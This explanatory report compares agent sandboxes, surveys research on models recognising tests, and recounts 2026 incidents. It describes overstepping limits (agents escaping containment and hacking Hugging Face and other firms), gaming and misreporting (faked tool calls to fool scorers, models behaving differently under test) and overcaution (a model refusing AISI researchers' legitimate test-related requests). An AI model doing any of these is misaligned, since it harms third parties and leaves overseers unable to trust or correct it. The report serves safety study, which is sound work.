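Claude Code and Codex both have built-in sandboxes, but with different defaults. The table compares them on a user's own computer, based on the developers' 2026 documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On |
| Files that commands can change | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders |
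| Network | Closed until someone approves a site | Closed until the user enables it |
| When the sandbox blocks a command | The agent may retry outside it, normally after approval | The agent asks for approval |

The first row matters most because a user who never turns on Claude Code's sandbox relies on permission rules and approvals alone. Even when on, the sandbox covers only shell commands, not the tools that read and edit files or the servers that connect external tools. By default, sandboxed commands can also read almost the entire computer, including files with passwords. Anthropic advises users who want a single boundary to run the whole program in a container or something similar. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex already runs in an isolated container, which can use the network and any stored secrets during setup. It then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network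 before the agent starts work.

A product can have different limits in an unattended test than in ordinary use, because nobody is there to approve anything. Claude Code may be less restricted if the tester uses the mode that skips permission prompts. A command that the sandbox blocked can then run again outside it, and by default commands can contact any site that isn't expressly forbidden. Codex can also run without prompts, but it then stays within whatever sandbox the tester has set, so it may be more restricted than in ordinary use, when an employee can approve exceptions.

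Some protections also depend on information from outside the sandbox. Codex always asks for approval before a destructive call to a connected tool if the tool's entry marks it as destructive. This safeguard doesn't apply if the tool's developer forgot the label, and a test with correctly labelled mock tools would not reveal the problem. Codex also sends no activity records to a company's monitoring system unless someone turns this on, so a team that had complete logs during testing may have far fewer records after release.

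It isn't clear how many agents have a sandbox. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for 9 of 30 widely used agents, mostly coding and browser agents. For 7 of the 13 agents that automate business work, the documentation described ways to set up safeguards but no sandbox. The index used only public information up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the products, so the other 21 agents may have sandboxes that aren't publicly documented. The 9 with documented sandboxes may not have them turned on in everyday use. Business agents often act through connections to customer databases instead of running their own code, so the permissions on those connections may matter more than a sandbox.

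### What an agent can learn from inside

A sandbox can keep an agent away from outside systems and still reveal a lot about who is running the agent. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on their research platform and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside network access except to internal proxies, which the agent needed to reach a language model.

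The agent identified AISI from names in the network settings and in the certificates that servers use to prove their identity. It worked out an employee's full name from a username in the container's settings, and identified the cloud provider and hardware. One request to a permitted service returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had trained for its research. The agent used these names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's work. Calling a single model, which was all the agent had to do, didn't require access to this list.

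After each round, the researchers tried to remove the clues. They added another proxy that hid AISI's internal addresses and gave the agent dummy access keys. The agent then bypassed the proxy, connected directly to outside services and found AISI's name in their certificates. Allowing connections only through the proxy would presumably have prevented this, but many of AISI's tests need outside services.

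OpenClaw had been told to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would do this unprompted. But it shows that an agent with web access could pass an employee's name or details of internal systems to a stranger, for instance if a malicious web page included a request for them. The agent also concluded that it was in a test, which could change its behaviour. Removing more clues may not prevent this, because an unusually empty computer also suggests a test.

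## Do agents behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

An agent that concludes it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would have. The term "evaluation awareness" covers three claims that need separate evidence: that a model can identify a test when asked, that it mentions unprompted that it may be in one, and that it acts differently as a result. Only changed behaviour makes a test result misleading, but most published figures cover recognition or mentions, which are easier to measure.

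### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Asking a model whether a conversation was a test introduces an idea that the model may not have considered during the task. A correct answer therefore shows only that the model could have noticed the test.

A newer model can recognize tests more often than its predecessor but mention them less often. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's figures for two Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Counting only mentions would therefore make the newer model seem less aware.

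A model may mention that it could be in a test and then carry on as if the situation were real, so a mention doesn't establish that its behaviour changed. Behaviour can also change without any mention. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggesting that models trained on knowledge of how tests are designed may act more safely even when their reasoning never refers to a test.

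Some papers don't clearly separate recognizing a test from behaving differently during one. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, report a "behavioral flip rate" of about 70% for six small open-weight models. They rewrote prompts and altered the models' internal activity, then counted how often a model changed its label for a prompt from "evaluation" to "deployment". The experiment measured recognition and did not test whether the models carried out any task differently.

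### How AISI rebuilt a coding agent

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers started from Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model plays the user and writes the tools' replies. Without close guidance, that model may invent suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results or play an unconvincing user. The researchers therefore routed Claude Code's traffic through a proxy and inspected the requests it sent to Anthropic. They used these requests to work out which tools Claude Code has, its pattern of requests and how it manages long conversations, then wrote a matching system prompt and a fixed set of tools. The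 result imitates a version of Claude Code that Anthropic might use internally, although a language model still writes the tool results.

To check the imitation against real sessions with similar tasks, the researchers took logs of AISI's own staff using Claude Code, had a language model summarise each session as a task, and ran those tasks in the rebuilt scaffold. They then showed a model one real transcript and one test transcript in random order and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the other two Claude models did worse than chance. The researchers did not run this comparison with GPT-5.

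On ordinary coding tasks, then, the scaffold left few clues that these models could use. But all three Claude models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, and they often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive. In these scenarios, the agent might have to write training data that makes a model less inclined to protect itself from being changed or replaced, and sometimes that model was the agent itself. The rebuilt scaffold still helped somewhat, since Sonnet 4.5 picked the original Petri's runs as more test-like in 74% of comparisons between the two.

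Sonnet 4.5 also brought up testing unprompted in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively. AISI never saw GPT-5 do this, but it couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so that result isn't comparable with the others.

Counting how often an agent mentions being tested is difficult because Petri lets the second model rewind a conversation and try another approach, which it often does after the agent refuses or suspects a test. An agent might mention a test in one branch and not in the next. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate figures for the last branch, any branch and the average over branches. A tester who looked only at the last branch would miss the mentions removed by rewinding and see only the runs in which the agent was least suspicious or didn't voice its suspicion.

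The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. A grading model flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every run in the sample to be a false alarm. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused openly, particularly when the research aimed to reduce a model's autonomy. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have passed if it sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught.

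Sonnet 4.5 also refused two real requests from AISI's researchers, so the refusals were not purely a reaction to the test. One request was to format text describing this study's scenarios, and the other was to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed to the second after reading a file that explained why the work mattered, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and both requests were about testing AI, so they may have looked like tests too.

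### Clues in the task and clues in the environment

Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the task (what the agent has to do) from clues in the environment, such as how users write and what tools return. For the database agent from earlier sections, a task clue would be a request to delete records that a court has told the company to keep, with a colleague's password stored in a readable file. An environment clue would be a table of ten invented customers.

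Better engineering can remove many environment clues, as the rebuilt scaffold did. Task clues are harder to remove because the dangerous situation is the reason for the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes a similar pattern when open-weight models faced staged opportunities to misbehave. Whether the task was plausible mattered more than how realistic the scenario was. The prompt could also be a clue, since awareness of being tested disappeared when the researchers removed instructions telling the models to reflect on their own thinking.

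A test can still represent production even if the task hints that it is a test. Souly and colleagues argue that if the same tasks come up equally often in testing and production, the agent will be equally suspicious in both. This is a good argument for a support agent, which meets angry customers in both settings. It is weaker for sabotage, because the tasks used to test for it, such as helping to retrain the agent itself, rarely come up in production. An agent given such a task in production might also mistake it for a test, much as some agents in 2026 mistook real systems for simulated ones.

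Small models seem to rely on cruder clues than larger ones. Singh and Chaudhary asked models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. For models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned either formatting, such as multiple-choice options, or details that looked artificial. In the largest models they tried, at roughly 12 to 14 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recalling a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the request. Removing answer letters may therefore keep a small model from recognizing a test, but not a larger one. The models' stated reasons may not be what determined their answers.

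### How well models recognise tests when asked

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent runs. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, not the share of transcripts it labels correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

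*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated this work with newer tests, more varied real conversations and 12 models as judges. It contains 746 transcripts.

| | Chats | Agent runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 315 | 98 | 413 |
| Real use | 188 | 145 | 333 |

After reading a transcript, the model answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation and whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. The model's score for the transcript is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model from a list of 20, because questions that work well for one model can work badly for another. Using Needham and colleagues' fixed set would have understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

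Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best, so recognition will probably keep improving.

Some of this performance may come from the mix of chats and agent runs. Chats make up 76% of the tests but only 56% of real use, so labelling every chat a test and every agent run real use would give an AUROC of about 0.60 without using anything else in the transcripts. The judges did much better, but 0.5 is too low a baseline for this collection.

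The 62% from AISI's comparison is comparable to an AUROC of 0.62, since both describe how often a model ranks a test above a real transcript. It differs from 0.89 partly because Opus 4.6 is a newer model. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. AISI drew them from the same source for both the tests and the real transcripts, whereas EvalDetectBench compares benchmark questions with real users' requests.

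Writing style makes both results harder to interpret. When six models scored one another's real coding sessions on how much they resembled real use, which model wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge scored Opus 4.5's sessions highest. In AISI's comparison, all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge had produced the test transcripts itself. The pre-release Opus 4.5 may therefore have judged its own test runs realistic because of how they were written, in which case 62% understates how recognisable the test environment was.

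The same six models labelled these real sessions as tests about half the time. AUROC doesn't reflect these errors because it depends only on how the transcripts rank against each other. The errors could matter a great deal for safety, since a model that often mistakes real work for a test may behave in production as it does in tests.

Scores can also overstate how well models recognise tests, because a model may be relying on exam-style wording. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. On Needham and colleagues' chats, the best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The best score fell to 0.622 on prompts where exam-style wording was no longer a reliable sign of a test. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, little better than guessing. It had been calling nearly every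 exam-style prompt a test, including those from real use.

### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Because a model may recognise a test without saying so, a tester could look for signs of recognition inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tried this on six open-weight models, using a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, to separate honesty-test prompts from real conversations. At its best layer, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the test prompts contained no sign of awareness.

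The probe's reading for a given prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction in the network. Yet when the researchers strengthened the internal signal that the probe measures, models mentioned tests more often. The signal can influence what a model writes, but its presence doesn't establish that the model has recognised a test or is using that information.

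The basic difficulty is that nobody knows, for a particular prompt, whether a silent model noticed. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by building a model that reveals it:

1. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. These describe a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested.
2. They trained it further to leave tests out of its written reasoning but keep adding the sign.
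3. They checked that the sign responded to what the model was told. On harmful requests from the HarmBench set, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally, 94.3% when the prompt announced an evaluation, and none when the prompt ruled one out.
4. They applied three kinds of detection method to the model's internal activity before the sign appeared, to see whether any could predict it.

None of the methods was reliable. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, and on one set none was clearly better than chance. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy setting because their model relies on conspicuous clues. So if a model mentions being tested less often, a company can't yet conclude that it is less aware of being tested. Nor can the company use these methods to rule out awareness that the model doesn't mention.

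The approach doesn't yet work for agents. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with tools, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of answers even when the prompt announced an evaluation, probably because the training examples looked like ordinary benchmark questions. The researchers also trained one model to produce the sign, so it may not track awareness in other models. Even when the sign shows that a model recognized a test, it doesn't show whether the model behaved differently as a result.

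### Does suspicion change what a model does?

Researchers can test this directly by inserting or deleting a sentence such as "this may be a test" in the model's written reasoning, letting the model continue, and comparing the results. Donnelly and colleagues summarise two such studies, which had different results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, less often when the edited reasoning referred to a test. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that the edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

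The two findings are compatible. The studies used different models and measured different things, and a model could give the same answers to questions while becoming more careful about covert actions. Small effects after deleting a mention of a test are also hard to interpret, because the model may have the same thought again. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before it mentioned a test and let it continue. The model returned to the same kind of suspicion in 66% of the continuations. They note that earlier work on Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, had found that the sentence mentioning a test itself drove the change in behaviour.

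Other researchers alter a model's internal activity instead of the text, a method called steering. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), the model QwQ mentioned a test on 22.9% of harmful requests without steering. Steering it away from awareness of being tested reduced this to zero, and steering it towards awareness raised it to 54.7%. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the accompanying changes in safety-relevant behaviour differed between models in size and direction.

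*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a better-known example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. With some of these suppressed, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if it had been behaving better because it suspected a test. But a feature for suspicious content might also help a model recognise a real scam, so suppressing it could make the model less safe for reasons unrelated to tests. Zhuang and Aranguri also point to evidence that steering in unrelated directions can reduce test awareness as much as steering designed to reduce it.

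#### What the model thinks the test is for

Zhuang and Aranguri's main experiment helps explain why the effects vary so much. They gave each of 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B 500 times and sorted the runs by what the model wrote about being tested.

| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
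| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, with no stated purpose | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The model usually refused when it thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but when it thought the test was of whether it could follow instructions, it refused only slightly more often than when it mentioned no test. A single "awareness rate" combines these cases, so it is a poor measure of how far a safety score is off.

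The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, 10 points above the rate in runs with no mention of a test. Subtracting those 10 points would not give a sound estimate of refusals in production. The most blatantly harmful requests may both look most like safety tests and be the easiest to refuse, in which case some of the difference would remain even if the model suspected nothing. The researchers also picked these 55 requests because they produced the most awareness of being tested. A follow-up experiment inserted sentences about tests into the reasoning, but it doesn't establish the cause because the paper describes the direction of its effect inconsistently.

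### Results can be too good or too bad

A model that suspects it is being tested may look safer than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also list the possibility that it instead behaves badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In ability tests, it might deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

Nayan and colleagues measured how describing the situation in the prompt changed 35 open-weight models' compliance with harmful requests. Without a description, the models complied with 18.0% of requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the answer lowered this to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly further, to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical made almost no difference on average, though it raised Qwen2 7B's compliance by 30 percentage points.

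Nayan and colleagues found that models were more careful when told that the situation was real than when told nothing. This finding doesn't support their claim that benchmark results are optimistic upper bounds on safety, at least as a general rule. However, they tested fairly small chat models that were told their situation explicitly, and an agent that infers its situation from clues may react differently.

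A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean more harm, either. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, describing a task as hypothetical instead of real reduced one model's firm refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% to 11.4%), because ambiguous answers replaced most of the lost refusals.

An agent that suspects a test could also become careless, as the models in SameFact may have done because their prompt mentioned a mock sandbox. Suppose the database agent errs in 10% of the risky situations it believes are real, and always believes production is real. During testing, it suspects a test in 40% of risky situations. If suspicion makes it careful and it errs in only 2% of those cases, the tester measures an error rate of 6.8%. If suspicion makes it careless and it errs in 30% of them, the tester measures 18%. Both reactions can also occur in the same test.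 If the agent becomes careful in about 29% of all risky situations and careless in about 11%, the tester measures about 10%, which matches the production rate only because the two effects happen to cancel out.

Testers who don't know which reaction dominates can't correct the result by adding a safety margin, because the true rate may be higher or lower than the measured one. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

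## What did agents do when test environments reached real systems?

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. In several cases in 2026, agents attacked outside companies or people during tests of their hacking ability. To measure the models' full ability, the testers had switched off the filters that limit hacking in the public versions.

The agents reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary meant to keep them offline, then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's agents used a connection that nobody knew was open in test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

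A second testing firm disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later described incidents involving AISI and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. The problems in Irregular's environments were therefore probably not limited to Anthropic's models.

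### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the attack to May. An agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to get out through the internal service that supplies software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26, agents had also used it to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity.

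OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package service. Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other.

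Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems, using login tokens they had found online and flaws in the company's software. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI linked it to the agents on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and Hugging Face recognised the credentials as stolen.

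### What the agents wanted

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that getting the benchmark's answers was not the agents' main motive, although OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, worked with them under contract. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

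In an ExploitGym task, the agent must attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. Most of the agents that looked for another way to get the flag had tasks in which the weakness couldn't be exploited. Within hours, they worked out how to compute the flags without attacking the program. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

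The agents broke into a company to find a way around this check, but OpenAI hadn't implemented it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have submitted the computed flags and passed. Keeping answer keys off the internet would not have removed the agents' motive for the break-in.

Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn how to cheat. Only wanting a high score for themselves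 doesn't explain this behaviour.

In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents also faked at least one tool call, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. In the cases the investigators saw, the fakes were small trials, and the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders or monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs. Either way, the trials are a reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

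OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators couldn't run the main model. They used AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and these agents often made mistakes. They also didn't examine how the behaviour developed in training.

### Three Claude models and the same false statement

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

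All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and put no limits on where it could look for the flag. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open. The three incidents involved different models.

| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
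|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Action | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Evidence that the target was real | A live company website and a database of production data | A public package registry that required a working email account | A cloud account with no connection to the exercise |
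| Conclusion | Real, in all four runs | Simulated, after initial doubts | Real |
| Response | Continued | Continued | Stopped |

Opus 4.7 did the most damage, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The fact that the system was real did not make it stop in any of the four.

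Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates, and partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine. An agent in production will see the same certificates and date, so this reasoning could lead it to mistake a real system for a simulation.

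Mythos 5 never reconsidered its conclusion that it was in a simulation, even as evidence to the contrary grew. It tried to find money for a phone number so that it could open an email account, which few simulations would require. When automated scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the simulation. One scanner belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

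The research model stopped without anyone telling it to, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic notes that this was its newest model and that the pattern would fit more advanced models behaving better, but it warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The evidence for a trend is weak because the models had different tasks and clues, and the research model's clue was unusually direct. A fair comparison would put all three models in the same imitation of a real company, with the same clues at the same points.

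The July count was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four happened in environments built by the same evaluation partner, and in all of them the prompt had told Claude it was offline.

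### AISI's agents and the open-source project

AISI's agents had no such false information about the network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and they did not break out of their sandbox. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
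|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

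An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The 10 runs are therefore not independent failures, and the difference between Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and Sol (1 of 35) may partly reflect which agents found this material.

The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but AISI only discovered it on July 28, when its general security monitoring, which wasn't designed to watch the test, flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The maintainer had to catch the malicious code, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human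 vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The instructions partly explain why agents acted this way. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the prompt listed which networks were in and out of scope, but it set no rules for using the public internet and didn't forbid deceiving people. In several runs, a configuration error also marked the intended way into the network as out of scope, so the task looked impossible to complete within the rules. But AISI found that agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

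### Why 6 in 141,006 and 10 in 122 can't be compared

Dividing the figures gives a rate of 0.004% for Anthropic and 8.2% for AISI, about 1,900 times as high. This doesn't mean that AISI's agents were that much more dangerous, and Mythos 5 was involved in both cases.

The two rates are hard to compare, mainly because all 122 of AISI's runs had internet access, whereas Anthropic's 141,006 are runs in which Claude could have obtained it. If only 1,000 of Anthropic's runs had a working connection, the rate among them would be 0.6%, and if only 100 did, it would be 6%, close to AISI's. The fourth incident adds to the uncertainty because it came from runs outside the 141,006.

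The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. AISI counted actions outside the scope of the test, including failed ones, and the most serious attempts it recorded failed. Anthropic's definition would probably exclude some of AISI's 10 runs.

The tasks and controls differed too. AISI used one difficult challenge, sometimes with a faulty prompt, while Anthropic's review covered many kinds of test. AISI's prompt listed forbidden networks, whereas Anthropic's allowed Claude to look anywhere but stated that the internet was unavailable. The filters against hacking were off in the affected runs at both organisations. AISI's staff ended all its runs soon after the alert, which may have prevented further actions, while Anthropic found its incidents only afterwards.

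A count of zero is just as hard to interpret. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This doesn't show that METR's agents behaved better, since they may have had less access or easier tasks. The scan may also have missed incidents, as Anthropic's first scan missed one.

### Infrastructure errors, or a disregard for limits?

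In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to a failure in how the tests were set up and run than to a failure of the models' alignment. Several security practitioners and analysts questioned the general alarm. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, said the OpenAI case was more about containment than about attackers, and that the same was true of Anthropic's. In his view, long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Willison, a software developer, found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" because its agents had internet access and no filters. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, analysts asked whether the disclosures were partly marketing and pointed out that the models had not started hacking unprompted.

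Closing the test environments' connections to real systems would have prevented Anthropic's and AISI's incidents. Most of the attacks in Anthropic's incidents used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, but they also relied on shared credentials and on tokens that other people had left exposed.

But access explains only how agents reached real systems, which is the exposure part of the harm rate, and not what they did there. The three Claude models all had the same false information, yet Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, while the research model stopped. Willison's point can also support the opposite conclusion, because if agents with internet access predictably attack real people, their own restraint offers little protection.

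The infrastructure explanation is weakest for OpenAI. The network blocked its agents' requests, and they looked for a way around the block, so an open connection did not mislead them. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

Training had probably encouraged this. In one training task OpenAI describes, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In the ExploitGym tests, agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had more time to reason, so a short test might have shown the same model staying within its limits.

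AISI's case falls somewhere in between. An agent that invents people to put pressure on a maintainer might believe the maintainer is simulated, or it might not care. AISI describes the evidence as mixed and can't yet tell which is true. Its results cast some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, because some agents went beyond the scope stated in AISI's prompt. But that statement didn't address the public internet, so nobody knows whether a complete one would have worked.

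Anthropic has changed its position since July. TechSpot quotes the company calling the incidents a "failure of operational security" and acknowledging that its models are not "perfectly aligned". noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that the September assessment contradicts the July explanation. Both explanations can be true, since the open connection made the attacks possible and poor reasoning about it let them continue.

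OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that their public products would have behaved differently. Anthropic expects that its standard safeguards would have blocked the attacks. OpenAI cites the 100-fold drop in attempts to compromise infrastructure that it measured after the incident. According to its technical report, however, the experiments are preliminary, and the comparison is with the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. The report also attributes the result to the ChatGPT scaffold in one passage and the Codex scaffold in another, so it isn't clear which configuration produced it.

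It is uncertain how common such behaviour is. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in the summer that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. When METR called for independent investigations after the Hugging Face attack, it had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Those incidents make it hard to call the attack a one-off, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing the total number of runs.

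### What the organisations changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25 and removed the package service from the environments where the attack began. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent network barriers, with no direct or indirect route to the open internet. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions across training and testing, and adding more alignment training. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

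OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI developed the monitoring after it knew what to look for. The 30-minute rule may matter more, since staff did receive an alert on June 27 but let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

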